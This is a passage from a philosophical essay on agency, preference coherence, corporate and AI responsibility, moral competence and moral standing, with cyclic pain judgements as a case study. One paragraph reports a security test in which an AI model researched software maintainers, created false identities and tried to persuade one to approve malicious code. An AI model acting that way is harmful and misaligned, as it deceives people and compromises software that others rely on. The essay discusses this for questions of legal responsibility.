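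Some researchers have tried to turn the intentional stance into a measurement. As the machine twitching on the floor showed, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, therefore ask how much better a goal explains a system's behaviour than chance does. A policy π is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation. Their measure is

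G(π) = P(π if someone optimised it for a random reward) / P(π if someone drew it at random).

If both origins are equally likely beforehand, and p is the probability that π came from optimisation, then G(π) = p/(1 − p). A policy that is 90% likely to have come from optimisation scores 9.

In a stricter version, only some states or moves carry a reward, so choosing well may require planning several steps ahead. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 simulated environments with ten states and four actions. They found a near-optimal policy for half of them, picked a random policy for the other half, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, since near-optimal policies did so less often. The twitching machine would presumably get a low score for goal-directedness.

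The measure thus requires more than coherence, though so far it works only in toy settings. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned a small language model in two ways, giving it feedback on every token or on only a few, and could often tell from the resulting models' internal activity which method they had used. But that activity may reflect how a model was trained without showing that the model pursues any goal.

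### Representations, goals and a board of trustees

Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) applies these three conditions to companies and machines. He thinks that being easy to interpret as an agent is evidence that something meets the conditions, but unlike Dennett, he doesn't think it is what makes something an agent.

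List argues that some companies meet the conditions for agency. Economists explain what a firm does by attributing goals and beliefs to it, and their explanations would be worse if they didn't. If we need a property to explain something well, we have provisional grounds for thinking that the property is real. The argument doesn't apply to every group, because nobody needs to attribute goals to the set of pedestrians on a street.

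Coherence isn't one of the three conditions, but List thinks that group agents must meet some standards of rationality to function well. Suppose the foundation's three trustees vote separately on three claims:

| | Malaria is rising | If malaria is rising, we should fund nets | We should fund nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Trustee 2 | yes | no | no |
| Trustee 3 | no | yes | no |
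| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each trustee's own views are consistent. A foundation that adopted all three majority views could not act in line with them, because the first two together support funding nets and the third opposes it. It could avoid this by voting only on the first two claims and drawing the conclusion from them, but it would then fund nets although two of its three trustees are against doing so.

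List takes such results to show that a group's attitude to a question is not generally determined by its members' attitudes to that question, whether by majority rule or some other function. This is part of the case for treating the group as a separate agent. It also gives coherence a specific role, since without coherence the foundation has no settled view to act on.

Not everyone agrees that the foundation itself acts. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) recounts a dispute between the philosophers Peter French and Manuel Velasquez. French held that a corporation's decision-making rules turn the acts of many people into an intention of the corporation. Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, who have conscious minds, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Evidence of coherence can't settle the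 dispute, because both philosophers would expect a well-run corporation to be coherent.

A thermostat also meets the three conditions. Its sensor represents the temperature, its dial encodes a goal, and its switch acts on the basis of both. To exclude it, one has to add a condition, for instance that an agent's information could also serve other goals.

### A profile instead of a verdict

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the single question of whether something is an agent with five questions. The table applies Dung's minimum requirements to the three examples. Dung discusses the chess program's goals, but the other entries are inferred from the definitions.

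| Dimension | Minimum requirement | Thermostat | Chess program | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | seeks or maintains some state in many kinds of situation | barely | yes | yes |
| Autonomy | starts acting without someone's prompt | yes | only after the opponent moves | yes |
| Efficacy | changes the world without someone else's help | yes | only on the board | yes, through its staff |
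| Planning | has learned that some outcomes help to bring about others | no | only if it learned to play by training | yes |
| Intentionality | acts for reasons that it can reflect on | no | no | arguably |

On this account, one system has more agency overall than another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. The thermostat does better than the chess program on autonomy and efficacy but worse on goal-directedness, so neither has more agency overall. Dung treats goal-directedness as basic because the other abilities would have no purpose without goals.

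The account also allows a system's profile to change with its equipment. Dung classes language models without additions as lacking autonomy and efficacy, since they respond only when prompted and produce only text. More recent systems combine a model with software for memory, tool use and planning. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, describe these systems as working for extended periods with considerable self-direction. Adding such software could leave a model's preferences exactly as coherent as before while increasing its agency on at least two dimensions.

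The table has no separate row for coherence, but Dung's account of goals relies on it to some extent. A system that moved from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A whenever it could would not be maintaining any of the three. If all its preferences formed such cycles, it would hardly have goals. A cycle confined to a small part of its behaviour, like the officer's, would leave most of its goals intact.

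The connection is closer at a higher level of goal-directedness, where a system chooses actions by calculating the value of their outcomes, not out of habit. Experimenters can test for this in animals by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unpleasant to it. If the rat immediately presses less, before it can learn that pressing now leads to unpleasant food, it was probably acting on the food's value. A system that evaluates outcomes on one scale will have coherent preferences as long as the scale stays the same. But a record of orderly choices doesn't reveal the connection between values and actions that experimenters test for.

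### The coherent thief

The foundation's treasurer steals from it. He ranks every way of keeping the accounts by how much he expects to gain, taking into account the chance that an auditor notices. His preferences satisfy every condition from acyclicity to independence, and no broker could use him as a money pump by leading him through a series of trades that leaves him with a sure loss. His coherence doesn't make his conduct right, and he might have stolen less if he had been less coherent.

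His coherence does not make him answerable either. Suppose he instead preferred robbing the nets fund to robbing the surgery fund, the surgery fund to the schooling fund, and the schooling fund to the nets fund. The trustees would be just as justified in dismissing him. A pattern in his thefts might help to show that they were deliberate, but it would matter only as evidence of that.

List proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. An agent must be able to judge its options right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. It must have the information those judgements require, or reasonable access to it, and it must have control over what it chooses. The treasurer meets all three conditions despite his cyclic preferences, while the chess program fails the first even though its moves are orderly.

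A company might pass this test, since many have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge their decisions with reasons and get reasons back, which Pettit calls being "conversable". List thinks this matters because otherwise there can be harm for which nobody is held adequately responsible. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible might have corrected this.

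Wanting to fill a responsibility gap doesn't make a system an agent, though. When a hurricane causes damage for which nobody is to blame, we don't blame the hurricane. List therefore suggests that regulators allow autonomous AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if either the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on full responsibility for them. Where that is unrealistic, owners could be strictly liable for any harm, even without fault. Certifying that a system has coherent preferences would not be enough under either arrangement.

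Fourie adds that legal consequences do not require moral agency. Companies own property and answer lawsuits whether or not they have intentions of their own. In one of Fourie's examples, a security test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model researched a piece of software's maintainers, created several false identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. Behaviour like this fits a goal very well, which makes it predictable from the intentional stance, but a court can't determine from that fit whether the developer, the tester or somebody else should be held responsible. Fourie suggests considering legal agency for AI systems without presupposing that they are moral agents, and classes the idea as controversial.

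### Acting on moral reasons

Amartya Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools* describes a person who is coherent but lacks something required for morality. Economists often use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what he should do and actual choices. A person who fits this description may never choose inconsistently, but Sen calls him a rational fool if he has no use for the differences between these things.

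In one of Sen's illustrations, a stranger asks a man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and look for valuables. Both men pursue their interests consistently, but neither can trust what the other says.

Sen argues that an account of agency based only on coherent preferences leaves out commitment, which he distinguishes from sympathy. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes her ill is acting from sympathy. If the torture doesn't affect her own welfare, but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to act against it, she is showing commitment. A person capable of commitment may choose an option she believes will leave her worse off than an available alternative. Sen suggests that describing her requires a ranking of preference rankings,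 in which she can place the preferences she acts on below the ones she would like to have.

A defender of single rankings can include moral concerns in the ranking, just as the polite guest's choices became consistent once "the last apple" counted as a different option. This works, but it makes the ranking less informative. One guest may leave the last apple to be polite and another because he suspects a worm, yet both may have the same preferences over apples. The ranking records what they would choose but not their reasons, and praise and blame depend largely on those reasons.

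Haas and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI systems, which Wasson and colleagues adopt. They define moral performance as giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as doing so in response to the considerations that make those answers appropriate. The treasurer performs well if he turns down a bribe because he expects a trap, but the officer is also competent if she turns it down because taking it would cheat the children who need nets.

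Telling them apart requires changing the situation. The treasurer takes the bribe if there is no risk of a trap, but neither should change their answer if only the colour of the envelope changes. Wasson and colleagues test only one part of competence, the ability to weigh values against each other, and a model can pass their test by choosing options based on their position.

Asking the system for its reasons may not settle the matter either. The officer's explanations help an observer only because they match what she later does, and Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' stated values failed to predict their later judgements.

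### Whether agency gives a being moral standing

A moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, need not be accountable for anything. On what Dung calls the dominant view, moral patients are the sentient beings, those that can have pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Most philosophers accept that sentience is sufficient. Some now argue that it isn't necessary, because the right kind of agency would also be enough. Dung takes no side on this but sets out what the argument would need, which is roughly as follows:

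1. If a being has interests that matter to it, those interests count morally.
2. If a being has lasting preferences, can reflect on them and endorses them, their satisfaction matters to it.
3. A being could do all this without being conscious.
4. So a being could be a moral patient without being conscious.

The argument can't rest on coherent preferences alone, because then even the thermostat would have a moral claim on us to keep the room at 18°C. For Dung, minimal goal-directedness is necessary for any moral standing that comes from agency, but it doesn't make a system's interests matter to the system. Long-term plans give a system new interests, since shutting it down would frustrate those plans, but an interest doesn't matter more to the system just because it concerns next year. The argument therefore depends on whether the system reflects on its preferences and endorses them. Coherence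 helps only because a being whose preferences never lasted would have little to endorse.

A defender of sentience will reject the second premise. She can say that if a machine feels nothing, its endorsement is one more process inside it, and things can't go badly for it. The defender of agency can reply that people care about things they will never experience, such as how their children fare after they die, so a frustrated preference can be bad without feeling bad. But those people were once conscious, so the example doesn't show that preferences matter in something that has never experienced anything.

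Howells-Whitaker and Lazar avoid this dispute by asking about persons instead of patients. In John Rawls's political philosophy, a full and equal member of society is anyone who has two abilities, which he calls moral powers. One is a sense of justice, which lets a person understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes a life worthwhile, which Rawls calls a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens with very different views of the mind could share, and requiring sentience would commit it to one of those views. They also think that sentience alone cannot explain what people owe one another, since much of it concerns reasoning and choosing one's own way of life, not just feelings.

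Someone who finds the idea of persons without experience absurd can reject Rawls's conception for that reason, as Lazar briefly did in earlier work. Lazar and a coauthor now tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons but rethink what we would owe them, because such persons would differ from humans in what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. They don't believe that any current system has the two powers, or that future systems will acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in.

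Stability over time matters more for having a conception of the good than for sentience. A program that ran for a few minutes might feel pain, but it is much less clear that it could have such a conception, which Rawls expected a person to pursue over a whole life. The conception has to be coherent enough to guide many decisions, but someone with cyclic preferences among three charities could surely still have one.

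If coherent preferences were necessary for moral standing, the standing of a two-year-old who wants a different breakfast each time would be in doubt. On the sentience view, he has moral standing because he can suffer, however disorderly his preferences are. The agency view can agree, as long as it treats agency as another sufficient ground for moral standing and not as a requirement.

### A cycle of pains

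Careful moral judgements can also form a cycle. In the 1990s, Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed arguments that use a spectrum of slightly different cases. In a numerical version, 22 patients need treatment and a doctor can help only one. Patient 0 faces a year of agony at an intensity of 100. Each later patient faces pain that is a fifth weaker than the previous patient's and lasts twice as long, so patient 1 faces two years at 80 and patient 2 faces four years at 64. Patient 21 faces about 2.1 million years of pain at an intensity just below 1, comparable to a faint itch.

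The doctor finds two things plausible:

- A pain that is a fifth weaker but lasts twice as long is worse. So patient 1's prospect is worse than patient 0's, patient 2's is worse than patient 1's, and so on up to patient 21.
- A year of agony is worse than any length of faint itching. So patient 0's prospect is worse than patient 21's.

Together these form a cycle of 22 judgements. Unlike the self-torturer's settings, neighbouring cases differ in ways anyone would notice, so limited powers of discrimination don't explain the cycle.

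The doctor could escape by multiplying intensity by duration. Each step then makes the total 1.6 times as large, and the itch comes out about 19,000 times as bad as the agony. She keeps her judgements about neighbours and gives up the one about the ends. Alternatively, she could limit how much duration can add. Suppose a pain of intensity i that lasts t years has a badness of

i × t / (t + 100).

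The agony then scores 0.99 and the itch 0.92, so the agony is worse, as she thought. But only the first eight steps along the spectrum now make things worse. After that, each longer and weaker pain is less bad than the one before. For example, 512 years at intensity 13.4 scores 11.2, while 256 years at intensity 16.8 scores 12.1. Many people would find that hard to believe too. No assignment of numbers can fit all 22 judgements.

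John Broome holds that something must be given up, because "better than" is transitive by its meaning. "Taller than" means having more height, and if one person has more height than a second, and the second has more than a third, then the first has more than the third. The same holds for any comparative of this kind, including "better than", the comparative of "good". This resembles Davidson's comparison with length, but it concerns what is better or worse, not what anyone prefers. Relations that go round in a circle, such as "west of", don't compare how much of a property things have. One can travel west from London to Los Angeles, then to Tokyo, then back to London, but no place has more westness than another.

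Broome can also explain why the doctor's judgements mislead her. He distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, and nobody has experienced two million years. That is a fair reason to doubt her judgement about the ends of the spectrum, although shorter spectrums can raise a similar problem with less extreme numbers.

Temkin's view that different factors matter in different comparisons fits the spectrum well. Duration matters a lot between neighbours, because the pains are of a similar kind, but hardly at all between agony and an itch. If goodness were an amount that each outcome had by itself, these comparisons would have to fit one order, but Temkin doubts that it is. He could accept Broome's account of what "better" means and still say that the doctor's overall verdicts about which pain to relieve need not be transitive. Broome's account then wouldn't establish which verdict she should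 abandon, or that she must abandon any.

If Broome is right, at least one of the doctor's judgements is false. She has made a moral mistake, but people with perfectly orderly views make them too, and she is still a moral agent. If Temkin is right, she may have made no mistake. In both cases she has weighed intensity against duration in every judgement, and her answers would change if either changed. Wasson and colleagues hold that if no ranking fits a system's judgements, nobody is justified in attributing moral weighing to it. That is correct for weighing on a single scale, but the doctor seems to weigh in some other way, so a cycle alone can't show that a system ignores moral considerations. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to vary those considerations and see whether its answers change.

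Her cycle still makes her conduct harder to justify. Whichever patient she treats, another can object that she judges the pain he faces to be worse, and she can't deny it. She could draw lots, or treat whoever arrived first, and defend that as fair when she has no least objectionable choice. But that defence appeals to fairness between patients, which her ranking of their pains didn't include.
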